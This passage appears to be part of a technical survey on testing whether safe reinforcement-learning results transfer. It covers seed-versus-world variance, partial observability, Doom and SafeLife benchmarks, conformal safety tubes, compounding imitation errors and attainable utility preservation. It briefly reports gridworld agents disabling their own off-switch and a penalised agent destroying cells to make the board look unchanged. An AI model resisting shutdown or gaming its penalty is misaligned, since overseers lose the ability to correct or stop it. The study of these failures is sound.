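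Reveron-Fonseca's experiment shows how adding a reference agent can change the explanation of a result. The agent saw only a 5×5 patch of the board, and a network with memory beat one without by 25 percentage points. But the memoryless network was smaller and could not track how much time had passed, although episodes stopped after 32 steps and the reward shrank with every step. Reveron-Fonseca then gave the step number as an input to a memoryless network as large as the one with memory. On new maps it succeeded in 91.7% of episodes, compared with 95.0% for the network with memory and 65.1% for the same memoryless network without the step number. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from tracking time rather than remembering the board. In any test with a time limit, every agent being compared should receive the step number.

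### Seeds are not worlds

Han's 50 seeds all belong to one designed world, so they cannot show what would happen with other hazards in other places. For a claim about a class of worlds, the standard error of the average contrast is

SE = √(σw² / W + σs² / (W·S))

where W is the number of worlds, S is the number of seeds in each, σw is how much the true contrast varies between worlds, and σs is how much it varies between seeds within a world. More seeds shrink only the second term.

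Suppose σw is 0.15 and σs is 0.08. These values are illustrative, although 0.08 is close to the spread that Han's interval implies. The results are:

| Worlds | Seeds in each | Total runs per arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.034 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.024 |

With a single world, the standard error calculated from the seeds alone would be 0.08/√50, or 0.011, which is about 13 times too small. The experimenter couldn't tell, because one world can't show variation between worlds. For a fixed number of runs, using each world once gives the most precise estimate. Using two seeds per world reduces precision slightly but lets the experimenter estimate σw and σs separately.

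For the memoryless agent, Reveron-Fonseca found that variance between test maps was about 28 times the variance between training seeds. Estimating the gap between the two agents to within 5 points took 21 seeds on a fixed set of 64 maps. A claim about new maps would have needed 178 seeds, so adding maps is better than adding seeds. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a similar pattern for training data, with the choice of seed explaining at most 10% of the variance across three batches of data and eight seeds.

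Using too few seeds still makes results unreliable. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% interval shrank from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and that more seeds narrowed it only slightly. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree.

The driving results show how fragile a finding from a narrow set of conditions can be. In June 2026, *Seeing Before Colliding* reported that a method using a vision-language model cut catastrophes on medium-difficulty maps from 41% to 26%, with no clear change on easy or hard maps. The interval for the medium-map reduction, based on five seeds, excluded zero. In September, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reported on a method with the same name in the same simulator. This time there was no improvement on medium maps (26.0%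 against 28.0%), but there was on hard maps, and catastrophes on easy maps more than doubled. The two setups may differ in other ways, but the June interval did not reflect how much the result could change.

Running both arms in the same worlds with the same seeds usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because a world that is hard for both arms then affects that difference less. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that pairing helps only if the paired results are positively correlated.

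With 20 worlds and 5 seeds in each of the eight cells, and the same illustrative spreads, the standard error is about 0.024 for a main effect and about 0.049 for the interaction between noise and discovery. That is precise enough to detect the invented interaction of −0.12, but not the −0.04 effect of the changing latent state. Using the same 20 base worlds in all eight cells, with only the switches changed, should reduce both standard errors. Two arms would take 1,600 runs. Reveron-Fonseca's runs took about five or six minutes each on a laptop, so at that rate the whole design would take roughly a week.

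### A partial failure from 2019

In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues trained agents on 5×5 boards with walls, one lava square and one goal, then tested them on boards they had never seen. The standard agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Even after performing nearly perfectly on 1,000 training boards, it sometimes walked into lava on new ones.

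Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to average the estimates of nine networks, trained separately from different starting points. If one network wrongly rated a move into lava as best, the other estimates could correct the error. The second was a classifier, trained on a record of which moves had ended in lava, that blocked any move it rated too dangerous. The agent then tried its next choice. Both remedies reduced catastrophes considerably, but neither eliminated them. With more than 100 training boards, the agent with the classifier also solved fewer new boards than the standard agent, probably because the classifier blocked safe moves.

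The study includes one clean comparison of the kind a factorial design would provide. In one version the agent saw the whole board, and in the other it saw a 3×3 window and uncovered the rest as it moved. In this small world, partial observability reduced the share of new boards the agents solved, but the catastrophe rates were similar.

A longer version of the paper, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), added CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent sees images and must run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin. Similar methods did not significantly reduce catastrophes there, but the ensemble's uncertainty still helped to predict whether a catastrophe would happen within a few steps. A system could use that signal to ask a person to take over, which would help only if the person could respond in time.

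CoinRun differs from the boards in its images, physics and level length, so comparing them cannot show which difference made the methods fail. Timing is one plausible cause. Kenton and colleagues note that the blocker can stop only the last move before a catastrophe, and a jump may commit the agent to a catastrophe well before it lands. Testing this would require a board with delayed consequences but simple observations, or a version of CoinRun with its hazards marked.

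### How many training worlds are enough

No one has established how many boards an agent must train on to learn to avoid harm. Kenton and colleagues found that 1,000 were too few for a standard agent. They cite earlier work in which training on 10,000 similar boards gave perfect generalisation, but that work did not measure safety.

Recent studies mostly find that training in more worlds improves task performance. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), success in unseen rooms rose from 44.2% with two training rooms to 57.4% with eight. *RLVE* (2025) trained language models on reasoning problems and found that adding environments improved results on new ones, whereas more data from the same environments was not enough. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted exponents for how quickly performance improves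 with more environments, tasks or recorded attempts. For one model, these were 0.36, 0.23 and 0.09 respectively.

However, the variety of training environments can matter more than their number. *TerraZero* (2026) trained a driving policy on five synthetic towns with randomly generated goals. On unfamiliar maps, the policy's safety score was 0.722, within 0.018 of the best policy's, although other policies had trained on hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes. The paper attributes this result to how the simulator randomised each scene.

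Safety may also generalise worse than task performance. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) found that most algorithms did poorly on unseen tasks that required avoiding obstacles on the way to a goal, while tasks without obstacles were comparatively easy. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients whose metabolism the agent could not observe directly. Policies that met their safety limits on the training patients often violated those limits on new patients. A filter that predicted each patient's glucose and discouraged dangerous actions raised the time in the healthy range by 13–14% for strong algorithms. Unlike the 2019 blocker, the filter looked several steps ahead and adapted to the individual patient.

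The number of training worlds needed depends on the method and the generator, so an experimenter should measure it. Kenton and colleagues plotted catastrophes on new boards against the number of training boards, which ranged from 1 to 1,000. If such a curve is still falling at the largest number, the agent has not yet seen enough worlds for a poor result to be evidence against the method.

### What to fix before running

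Before seeing any results, the experimenter should write down the smallest effect that would support the claim. Reveron-Fonseca decided in advance that the network with memory had to beat the memoryless one with a clock by at least 15 points. The difference was 3.3 points and statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.041), which could have passed as evidence for memory without the threshold. Reveron-Fonseca recorded the claim as unsupported.

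The final test worlds should stay unused until the analysis is settled. Reveron-Fonseca set aside 64 maps and opened them only after committing to the analysis. Learning rates were chosen by a written rule, using three seeds that were excluded from the results. Experimental arms added later were labelled exploratory.

Deciding which runs to exclude needs the most care in a test of harm. The study of 3D viewpoints left out runs that failed to train, and Leike and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of theirs. That can be reasonable when testing what an algorithm can learn at its best, but in a harm test the runs that collapse may be the ones that do the damage. It is safer to exclude a run only when the computer fails, and then repeat it with the same seed.

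If the agent with the true latent state cannot do the task, the cell is uninformative and should not count for or against transfer. If the full agent avoids harm but completes less than, say, 80% as many tasks as that reference agent, the result should count as a failure, because a policy that does nothing could also avoid harm.

For the remaining cells, the claim at the start of this section requires harm to fall by at least 0.20. The result transfers if the estimated reduction is at least 0.20 and the whole 95% interval is above zero. It fails to transfer if the whole interval is below 0.20. Any other outcome is undecided and needs more worlds. With 20 worlds and a standard error of 0.034, the interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate, so a measured reduction of 0.10 would be a failure and one of 0.15 would be undecided.

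## Testing with noisy, high-dimensional observations

In the eight-cell design, switching from the exact label to the vector makes the observation both longer and noisier. A camera usually adds a third difficulty because different latent states can look alike. These difficulties have different remedies, so knowing only that an agent failed "from pixels" is not enough to know what would fix it.

### Size, noise and aliasing

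An observation's dimension is how many numbers it contains. A sharp photograph of a whole gridworld contains thousands, yet it shows the exact state. Noise is random variation in the observation while the latent state stays the same. A thermometer reading that wavers by a few degrees is noisy, but it is only one number.

Aliasing occurs when different latent states produce the same observations, as when a hot stove and a cold one look identical to a camera. A sharper picture does not help, so a robot needs memory or another sensor to tell them apart.

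Zaccaria's board has aliasing and some noise, but each observation is a single label. Han's larger task is noisy and partially observed, but each observation has only 24 numbers, so the task barely tests high-dimensional observations.

### What extra numbers cost

Suppose the robot is always in one of two contexts, and the safe action in one is the harmful action in the other. It observes *d* numbers, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. The contexts' average observations, or centres, are a distance δ = 4 apart. The robot estimates each centre by averaging *n* = 10 labelled examples from that context, then assigns every new observation to the nearer estimated centre.

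If the robot knew the true centres, it would make a mistake only when noise moved an observation more than halfway (2 units) towards the wrong centre. The probability of this is Q(2), or about 2.3%, regardless of *d*, where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. More training cannot reduce the error rate below this, but averaging two independent readings of the same context would cut it to about 0.2%.

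The robot has only estimated centres, however, and each estimate is slightly off in every one of the *d* dimensions. The rule compares observations along the line between the estimated centres. Because that line points slightly in irrelevant directions, noise from those directions leaks into the decision. The error rate is roughly

error ≈ Q( (δ²/2) / √(δ² + 2d/n) )

The numerator is the average margin in favour of the right context. Under the root, δ² is the noise that would remain even if the centres were known, and 2d/n is the noise added by estimating them.

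| Numbers in the observation | 2d/n | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any (centres known) | 0 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 4.8 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 29% |
| 57,600 (one Doom frame) | 11,520 | 47% |

The formula omits two smaller terms, δ²/n and d/n². Including them raises the middle two results to 4.6% and 30%, so the approximation is good enough for this purpose.

In this example every misread context leads to the harmful action, so the harm rate rises from 4% to 29% even if the part of the robot that avoids known hazards works perfectly. An experimenter who saw only the harm rates might blame that part. The robot would need about 420 examples of each context, instead of 10, to get back to 4% with 1,000 numbers.

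The penalty arises because the extra numbers contain only noise. If each of the 1,000 numbers distinguished the contexts as well as each of the original 24 did, the error rate would be almost zero. Real images fall between these extremes, since many pixels show the wall and neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other.

Learned visual features can remove much of the penalty. If a network trained on other images condenses the 1,000 numbers to 24 and keeps the two contexts 4 units apart, the error rate returns to 4%. If the network instead halves the distance between the contexts, the error rate is about 25%, hardly better than with the raw numbers. That could happen if the hazard appears only as a faint glow that did not matter for the network's original training. An experimenter can check for this before testing the agent by training a simple classifier to detect the hazard from the features.

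### Few latent states behind many pixels

A block MDP models the favourable case, in which a small number of latent states generate a huge variety of observations, but each observation comes from only one state. The observations therefore divide into blocks, one for each state. A function called a decoder maps every observation to its state, and the agent has to learn this function.

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues analysed this case in *Provably Efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019). Their algorithm works forward through an episode one step at a time and predicts from each observation which state and action came just before it. Observations of the same latent state have the same likely predecessors, however much their pixels differ, so the algorithm groups observations with similar predictions and treats each group as a state.

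If these predictions are different enough to separate the states, the number of episodes the agent needs grows with the number of latent states, actions and steps, and with the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders. The number of pixels matters only indirectly, because a larger image may require more candidates. Larger images make the nearest-centre rule so much worse because it has to estimate a separate value for every pixel.

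This gives some reason to expect a result from a small, visible world to still hold when the agent sees images. Once the robot has a good decoder, a kitchen with six relevant situations might require about as much experience of harm as a board with six states. But the block assumption rules out aliasing, as well as noise strong enough to make observations from two states overlap, as in the calculation above. The theory therefore covers high-dimensional observations but not partially observed control in general.

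### Checking that memory matters

A task can be partially observed even if the hidden information makes no difference to performance. Tao and colleagues call a task memory-improvable if their reference agent with more information outperforms the one without memory.

The POBAX test suite covers several forms of partial observability, including objects that move out of view and mazes where the agent does not know its position. The POBAX paper treats added noise as a weak test, because agents without memory already do well on noisy versions of simple balancing tasks. In the survival game Crafter, the suite crops the agent's inventory out of the image, so the agent must remember what it carries. Across the suite, three learning methods with memory, tested over 30 seeds, did better than an agent without memory and worse than an agent with more information.

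Tao and colleagues found that performance depended not only on the type of network but also on its width and the number of copies of the environment the agent learned from in parallel. They recommend fixing the width and the number of copies for each task before comparing agents.

Two additions would make the check more useful for harm avoidance. The first is to measure the gap in cost as well as in reward, because under a safety budget the whole effect can appear in only one of them. On Zaccaria's board, seeing the position raised reward and left cost almost unchanged. The second is to repeat the comparison without noise if memory helps. If the gap disappears, the agent was using its memory to average out noise, and we learn little about aliasing from the task.

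### Safe but less useful in Doom

Tomilin and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on how safely agents act when they learn from images. Their Doom benchmark, HASARD, has six tasks with three levels each. They trained six methods on every level, with five seeds and 500 million steps per run. They reduced the images from 160×120 pixels to 128×72 before passing them to the network.

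One method, PPO, is a standard learning algorithm that ignores cost. Another, PPOPID, penalizes cost and adjusts the penalty's weight during training, raising it when cost is above the budget and lowering it when cost is below. PPOPID met the budgets most reliably.

In the task Remedy Rush, the agent has one minute to collect items that restore health, each worth 1, 3 or 6 points. Every harmful item it picks up has a cost of 1. The higher levels have fewer one-point items, called vials, and a larger number of harmful items, and the lights go out at intervals.

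| Level | Vials / harmful items | PPOPID reward | PPOPID cost | Cost per point of reward | Human reward | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 / 40 | 38.19 | 4.90 | 0.13 | 51.04 | 5.65 |
| 2 | 20 / 60 | 32.92 | 5.15 | 0.16 | 34.72 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 10 / 80 | 13.51 | 5.14 | 0.38 | 36.91 | 4.22 |

PPOPID's cost stays near 5 on every level, but its reward falls by 65% from Level 1 to Level 3. Safety transferred in the sense that the method kept harm at about the level the designers allowed, but the agent became much less useful, which cost alone does not show. For each point of reward, it did about three times as much harm on Level 3 as on Level 1, so an operator who ran it until it had collected a fixed amount of health would see the total harm roughly triple.

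The fall came from the greater difficulty of collecting health without touching anything else, not from the shortage of vials. PPO, which ignores cost, earned 50.78 points on Level 1 and 53.16 on Level 3, though it picked up an average of 52 and 68 harmful items. The human player, who had a wider choice of actions, still collected health without touching other items fairly well on Level 3, averaged over ten episodes.

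The images are only part of the problem. In a separate test, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOPID for 100 million steps on each level in turn. It scored 18.82 points on Level 3, compared with 6.65 for an agent that spent all 300 million steps there, and both agents kept their average cost below 5. Both saw the same kind of images on Level 3, so the difference came from the order of training.

The human scores are useful because a fall in reward can also mean that a level is harder. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at moving enemies and must not hit bystanders. PPOPID's reward fell from 43.27 to 14.51 between Levels 1 and 3, again at a cost of about 5. The human's reward fell from 42.33 to 16.40, so the agent handled the harder level about as well as the person did.

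Training with a fixed penalty for cost gave a more extreme result in Remedy Rush. The agent earned 28.21 points on Level 1 but only 0.01 on Level 2, where its cost was 0.03.

Darkness in Remedy Rush is a form of aliasing, since the agent can see neither helpful nor harmful items. An agent could remember where the items were, or first fetch night-vision goggles, which stay visible in the dark. None of the methods consistently learned to seek out the goggles. Tomilin and colleagues list memory among the skills their tasks require, but all their agents had the same type of memory, so the results do not show how much memory contributed. Running the POBAX comparison on Remedy Rush would show this, especially if it included a version of the level with the lights always on.

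### Better images and levels without hazards

Tomilin and colleagues also tried giving agents images that were easier to interpret. In Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and incurs a cost for exceeding a weight limit. On Level 2, they recoloured every pixel according to the type of object it showed, and PPOPID's reward rose by 21% at a similar cost. In Precipice Plunge, where the agent climbs down into a cave, they added the true depth of every pixel, and reward rose by 34%. This second test used PPO, which ignores costs, so it doesn't show whether depth information helps the agent avoid injury on the way down.

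Recognising objects seems to account for only a small part of the difficulty. In the main results for Armament Burden on Level 2, PPOPID scored 5.50 and the human 16.85, so a 21% gain would close about a tenth of the gap. None of the agents learned to discard heavy weapons far from the delivery zone. The recoloured images have as many pixels as the originals and leave the same objects out of sight, so the test does not measure the effects of image size or aliasing.

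Testing an agent on a version of the task without hazards helps to separate poor vision from poor harm avoidance. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes five vision-only tasks that each have such a version. At Level 0 of one task, a robot only has to dock at marked places on a construction site. Level 1 adds hazardous areas, and Level 2 adds exhaust fans that the robot must also avoid.

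Ji and colleagues' single-robot results cover 40 navigation tasks and 6 speed-limited ones, but none of the vision-only tasks. Training on those at scale could be slow. When Tomilin and colleagues timed a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, training ran at 180 frames per second, compared with about 54,000 for HASARD on the same hardware. At those rates, 500 million steps would take 32 days in Safety-Gymnasium and under three hours in HASARD. Different training software explains part of the difference.

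### Obstacles of unknown size

A hazard can be hidden from an agent even when its observations are low-dimensional. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm that receives only nine numbers, which give the position and velocity of its tip and the position of its goal. The arm must reach past two pillars without observing their radius or exact position. Their usual positions are the same in every episode, so the arm can learn those by trial and error. The radius was 30 mm throughout training and up to 55 mm in the tests.

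When only collisions carried a penalty, the arm learned to pass the pillars with an average clearance of 9.6 mm. Hao then added a penalty that begins 80 mm from the surface and increases as the arm gets closer:

penalty ∝ ((80 − distance in mm) / 80)²

With the extra penalty, the average clearance rose to 47.9 mm. At the largest pillar radius, the arm reached its goal without a collision in 89.4% of episodes, compared with 9.5% without the penalty (30 seeds each). The arm followed the same path whatever the pillars' size, so it had not learned to adapt to them. Its buffer happened to be wider than the 25 mm by which they grew. The path was also about 19% longer.

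In one control experiment, Hao retrained the arm with the position of each pillar and the distance to its surface among the inputs. Without the extra penalty, it still collided in 83.1% of episodes at the largest radius, compared with 90.4% when the pillars were hidden, and the difference was not statistically significant. By the standard of Tao and colleagues, missing information did not limit this version of the arm. The reward gave it no reason to stay further away than necessary, and collisions barely hindered it because it could pass through the pillars. Raising the collision penalty 50-fold helped only a little, with 18.0% of episodes safe and successful at the largest radius.

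The extra penalty depends on the strong assumptions that the designer knows the pillars' positions and sizes during training and that the layout stays fixed. Hao acknowledges that if the layout changed between episodes, an arm that could not see the pillars would have no basis for avoiding them. Hao did not try varying the radius during training, an obvious alternative.

### Probabilistic guarantees from pixels

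A system can estimate how wrong its predictions might be and leave that much room, instead of keeping a fixed buffer. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) do this with camera images in *Pixels to Proofs*. One network condenses each image into a short vector, and another predicts how the vector will change after each action. A classifier marks the vectors that correspond to forbidden situations. The planner then looks for actions that keep the predicted path, and a tube around it that allows for prediction error, clear of the forbidden region.

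The width of the tube comes from conformal prediction, a way of turning past errors into a bound on future ones. The researchers run the predictor on data it was not trained on and use one of the largest errors as the bound. To keep the total chance of failure below δ over *T* steps, they allow each step a chance of δ/T. For example, 5% over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step. The chance that a new error exceeds all *n* previous ones is 1/(n+1), so this example needs at least 399 recorded errors to give a finite bound.

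Nath and colleagues prove that the true vector then stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof relies on several conditions:

- The errors during use must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, as if all of them came from one shuffled pool. A planner that picks its own actions may reach situations where the predictor is worse. Nath and colleagues record errors from varied starting points and goals, and they confine the tube to regions that the data cover. This makes the condition more plausible but does not guarantee it.
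- The controller must cope with every error within the bound.
- The underlying model has no noise, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state, and each state always produces the same image.

The theorem covers the tube but not the classifier, which is calibrated separately. A known rule in the simulator labels the classifier's training images as safe or forbidden, so the designers must already be able to identify the hazard. The classifier also judges each situation from a single image. If a hot stove and a cold one looked identical, a properly calibrated classifier would have to treat nearly all such stoves as forbidden. This aliasing would make the robot less useful but not more dangerous, provided the calibration data included hot stoves.

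In simulation, the tube greatly increased the share of safe trials on two of three tasks. In one, a robot had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. It obeyed the limit in 94% of trials with the tube and 31% without it. In another, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, and the tube raised the share of safe trials from 69% to 100%. In the third task, all trials were safe with or without the tube.

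Each task had only about 35 trials. Even with no violations in 35 trials, the true violation rate could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence, so these experiments cannot confirm a stricter guarantee. Nath and colleagues also used the planner to move a rope with two real robot arms, but without its safety constraints.

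## Testing when actions change the hidden state

In a closed loop, an agent's actions can lead it into situations that its recorded data do not cover, so it can make few errors on those data and still do a lot of harm once it acts for itself. This lack of coverage is also the weak point in Nath and colleagues' guarantee.

### How one error leads to others

Suppose a kitchen robot has learned to imitate an expert from recordings. In situations like the recorded ones, it errs on 1% of steps. An error takes it into an unfamiliar situation, such as one where its arm has knocked the stove's dial. There it errs on 20% of steps and has a 5% chance per step of returning to a familiar situation.

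Over a long run, the robot enters unfamiliar situations as often as it leaves them. If it spends a share *p* of its time in them, then 0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.05 × p, so *p* is 1/6. Its long-run error rate is

5/6 × 1% + 1/6 × 20% ≈ 4.2%

The expert hardly ever knocks the dial, so a test on the recordings would show an error rate of about 1%. The gap between the test results and the robot's actual behavior is wider if errors do harm only in unfamiliar situations, because the test would then show almost no harm, while the robot would do harm on 3.3% of steps.

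Short trials also understate the robot's error rate. If it starts in a familiar situation, it errs on about 1.7% of steps in a 10-step trial and 3.6% in a 100-step trial.

The result depends heavily on how easily the robot recovers:

| Chance of recovery per step | Time in unfamiliar situations | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 17% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 10.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% |

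All four robots would get the same score on the recordings. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to let each one act for as long as it would in real use. The experimenter could start some trials just after an error to measure recovery directly, without waiting for errors.

### How fast errors can accumulate

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the copy disagrees with the expert in a situation the expert would reach, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the total costs J of the copy π and the expert π* satisfy

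J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The copy leaves the expert's path with probability at most about Tε, and it may then incur the full cost on each of up to *T* remaining steps. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the extra cost could be as high as 10, compared with 0.1 if errors had no further consequences. With an ε of 1%, the bound is 100, which is the highest cost possible, so it is uninformative. The bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of the number of steps.

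Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound, J(π*) + *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the copy itself reaches and *u* is the most that a single error can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can turn the stove off again, *u* is small and the added cost grows at most in proportion to *T*. If the harm is irreversible, as when the kitchen has burned down, *u* can be as large as *T*, so the added cost can grow with *T*² and the improvement disappears.

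Their algorithm, DAgger, collects data from the situations the copy reaches. The copy acts, the expert labels each situation with the right action, and the copy trains again on all the data so far. This worked better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. A physical robot would have to get into dangerous situations before the expert could label them, although the algorithm allows the expert to control some steps in early rounds.

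Later results depend on whether the actions are discrete, like moves on a board, or continuous, like the forces in a robot's joints. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that, for discrete actions, changing the training loss can remove the bound's penalty for longer tasks. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, in some apparently harmless tasks with continuous actions, the error in use can exceed the error on expert data by a factor that grows exponentially with task length.

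*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that no change to the learning procedure alone can avoid this. It studies two other remedies: having the policy commit to several actions at a time, and collecting demonstrations that explore beyond the expert's usual path.

Small worlds usually have discrete actions, so a method can pass tests there without being exposed to exponentially compounding errors. Robot arm control is subject to such errors, and small errors can also compound after researchers edit a robot policy's internal activity.

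### Attainable utility preservation

Since irreversible changes are so costly, a designer might discourage them in general, without listing which ones are harmful. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does this, and it has the fullest documented record of moving from small worlds to a larger one. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward as

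R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer adds N auxiliary goals, which can be random and unrelated to the task. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could still collect for goal *i* if it took the action and then pursued only that goal. The penalty is the average change in these values compared with doing nothing, and λ sets its weight.

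Suppose the only auxiliary goal in the gridworld level with the box is to move the box to the top of the board. If the agent does nothing on this step, it could still earn 10 points for that goal. It could earn 9.8 after stepping sideways and 0 after pushing the box into a corner. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 for the step and 1 for the push.

Turner and colleagues show that easily reversible changes have little effect on the value of any goal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can always get from either state to the other within *k* steps, the value of any goal differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At their discount factor of 0.97, this limit is 1 for one step, 2.9 for three, and 33 for a change that the agent cannot undo.

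Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli ran the first tests on five small boards in *Conservative Agency* (2019). A standard agent pushed a box into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An AUP agent that could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board avoided all three. It also passed the other two boards, which check whether a penalty creates bad incentives of its own. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough for these results.

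A simpler AUP agent without a model still disabled the off-switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goals, which would also involve disabling the switch, so the penalty for disabling it was small. In the paper's worked example, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give 250 at the discount factor used in these tests. The SafeLife experiments used this simpler design, in which the penalty compares only the next step.

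### From gridworlds to SafeLife

SafeLife is a benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours. Removing a single cell can therefore set off changes that spread across the board over many steps. The agent can also disturb a moving pattern by approaching it, because the eight cells around the agent stop changing.

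In the "append" tasks, the agent earns points for creating life in marked squares, and in the "prune" tasks, for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns are often in the way. Damaging them does not change the reward, so the agent has no direct signal that they matter. In the "still" versions, nothing moves until the agent interferes, while the "spawn" versions contain spawners that keep producing yellow cells at random.

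*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) measures side effects by running the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes. It compares the average density of cells in each place with the density on a copy of the board where the agent never acted. This detects damage that appears only after the agent leaves. Averaging over many steps also avoids attributing most random variation to the agent.

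Turner and colleagues' agent saw a 25×25 window centred on its position. On the 26×26 boards of the SafeLife benchmark, this window would cover 92% of the squares. The policy received the exact type of each visible square, not an image. In the eight-cell design, SafeLife has unmarked hazards and actions that change the state, but its observations are exact and nearly complete. Turner and colleagues note that they had not evaluated AUP in partially observable worlds.

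They compared AUP with PPO trained on the task reward alone. They also tried a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives AUP's results relative to PPO, and the last column compares the simple penalty with AUP:

| Task | AUP side effects | AUP reward | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, lower reward |
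| prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, lower reward |
| append-still | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, lower reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, so the direction of the effect transferred. The size of the reduction varied a lot. AUP did better on append-spawn, the one task where the world changes on its own, than on two of the three static tasks. It also earned higher reward there, which is surprising for a safety penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent's learning, since the agent also learned faster once the penalty began.

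These figures describe the trained agent only. AUP does not prevent damage during training, which began with 100,000 random steps.

### Why the rankings reversed in a moving world

An experimenter who cared mainly about side effects and tested only on prune-still-easy and append-still would have chosen the simple penalty over AUP. In a static world, the agent causes every change, so penalising all change is close to penalising damage. When spawners add cells, the agent also loses reward for changes it did not cause and cannot easily prevent.

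Wainwright and Eckersley had already measured this effect on 100 fixed levels for each task. In the table below, the penalty weight goes from 0 to 1, and every score is a fraction of its maximum:

| Task | Task performance | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|
| append-still | 0.48 → 0.42 | 0.35 → 0.21 |
| append-spawn | 0.48 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.23 |
| prune-still | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.27 → 0.19 |
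| prune-spawn | 0.76 → 0.29 | 0.28 → 0.10 |

In the static tasks, the penalty prevented 40% of the damage on append-still and about 30% on prune-still, with a small loss in performance. On append-spawn, performance fell by 40% and damage hardly changed. On prune-spawn, the agent destroyed the yellow cells to bring the board back to its starting state. Disruption to yellow patterns rose from 0.09, about the level of random variation, to 0.87, while damage to green patterns fell, so the agent would have appeared safer if only the green cells had been scored.

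The penalty was even less useful in a navigation task where the agent only had to reach an exit. With a weight of just 0.1, the share of levels it completed fell from 64% to 6.7%, and damage to green patterns stayed about the same.

The problem had already appeared on one of the five small boards, where a pallet moves towards a person and the agent should leave it alone. When Turner and colleagues made AUP compare the world with its starting state, the agent blocked the pallet. A board with a few dozen states was therefore enough to predict the direction of the SafeLife result, though even a larger board would not have shown the problem if nothing on it moved by itself.

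The reversal does not always occur. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tested the simple penalty at a weight of 0.3. In a moving prune task, the penalized agent caused few side effects because it did very little, and it failed the task. In a moving append task, it did about as well as some of their own safer agents.

### Auxiliary goals at a larger scale

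In the gridworlds, each auxiliary goal assigned a random reward to every state. This was impractical in SafeLife, which has billions of states, because an agent would need far too much experience to learn the value of such a goal. Turner and colleagues instead trained a network to compress each screen into a single number, and used that number as the reward for one auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning the goal's value before the penalty began.

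A cruder goal, which randomly weighted the pixels of a shrunken screen, did little on most tasks but cut side effects by 48% on append-spawn. AUP can therefore work with a fairly arbitrary goal, though not reliably.

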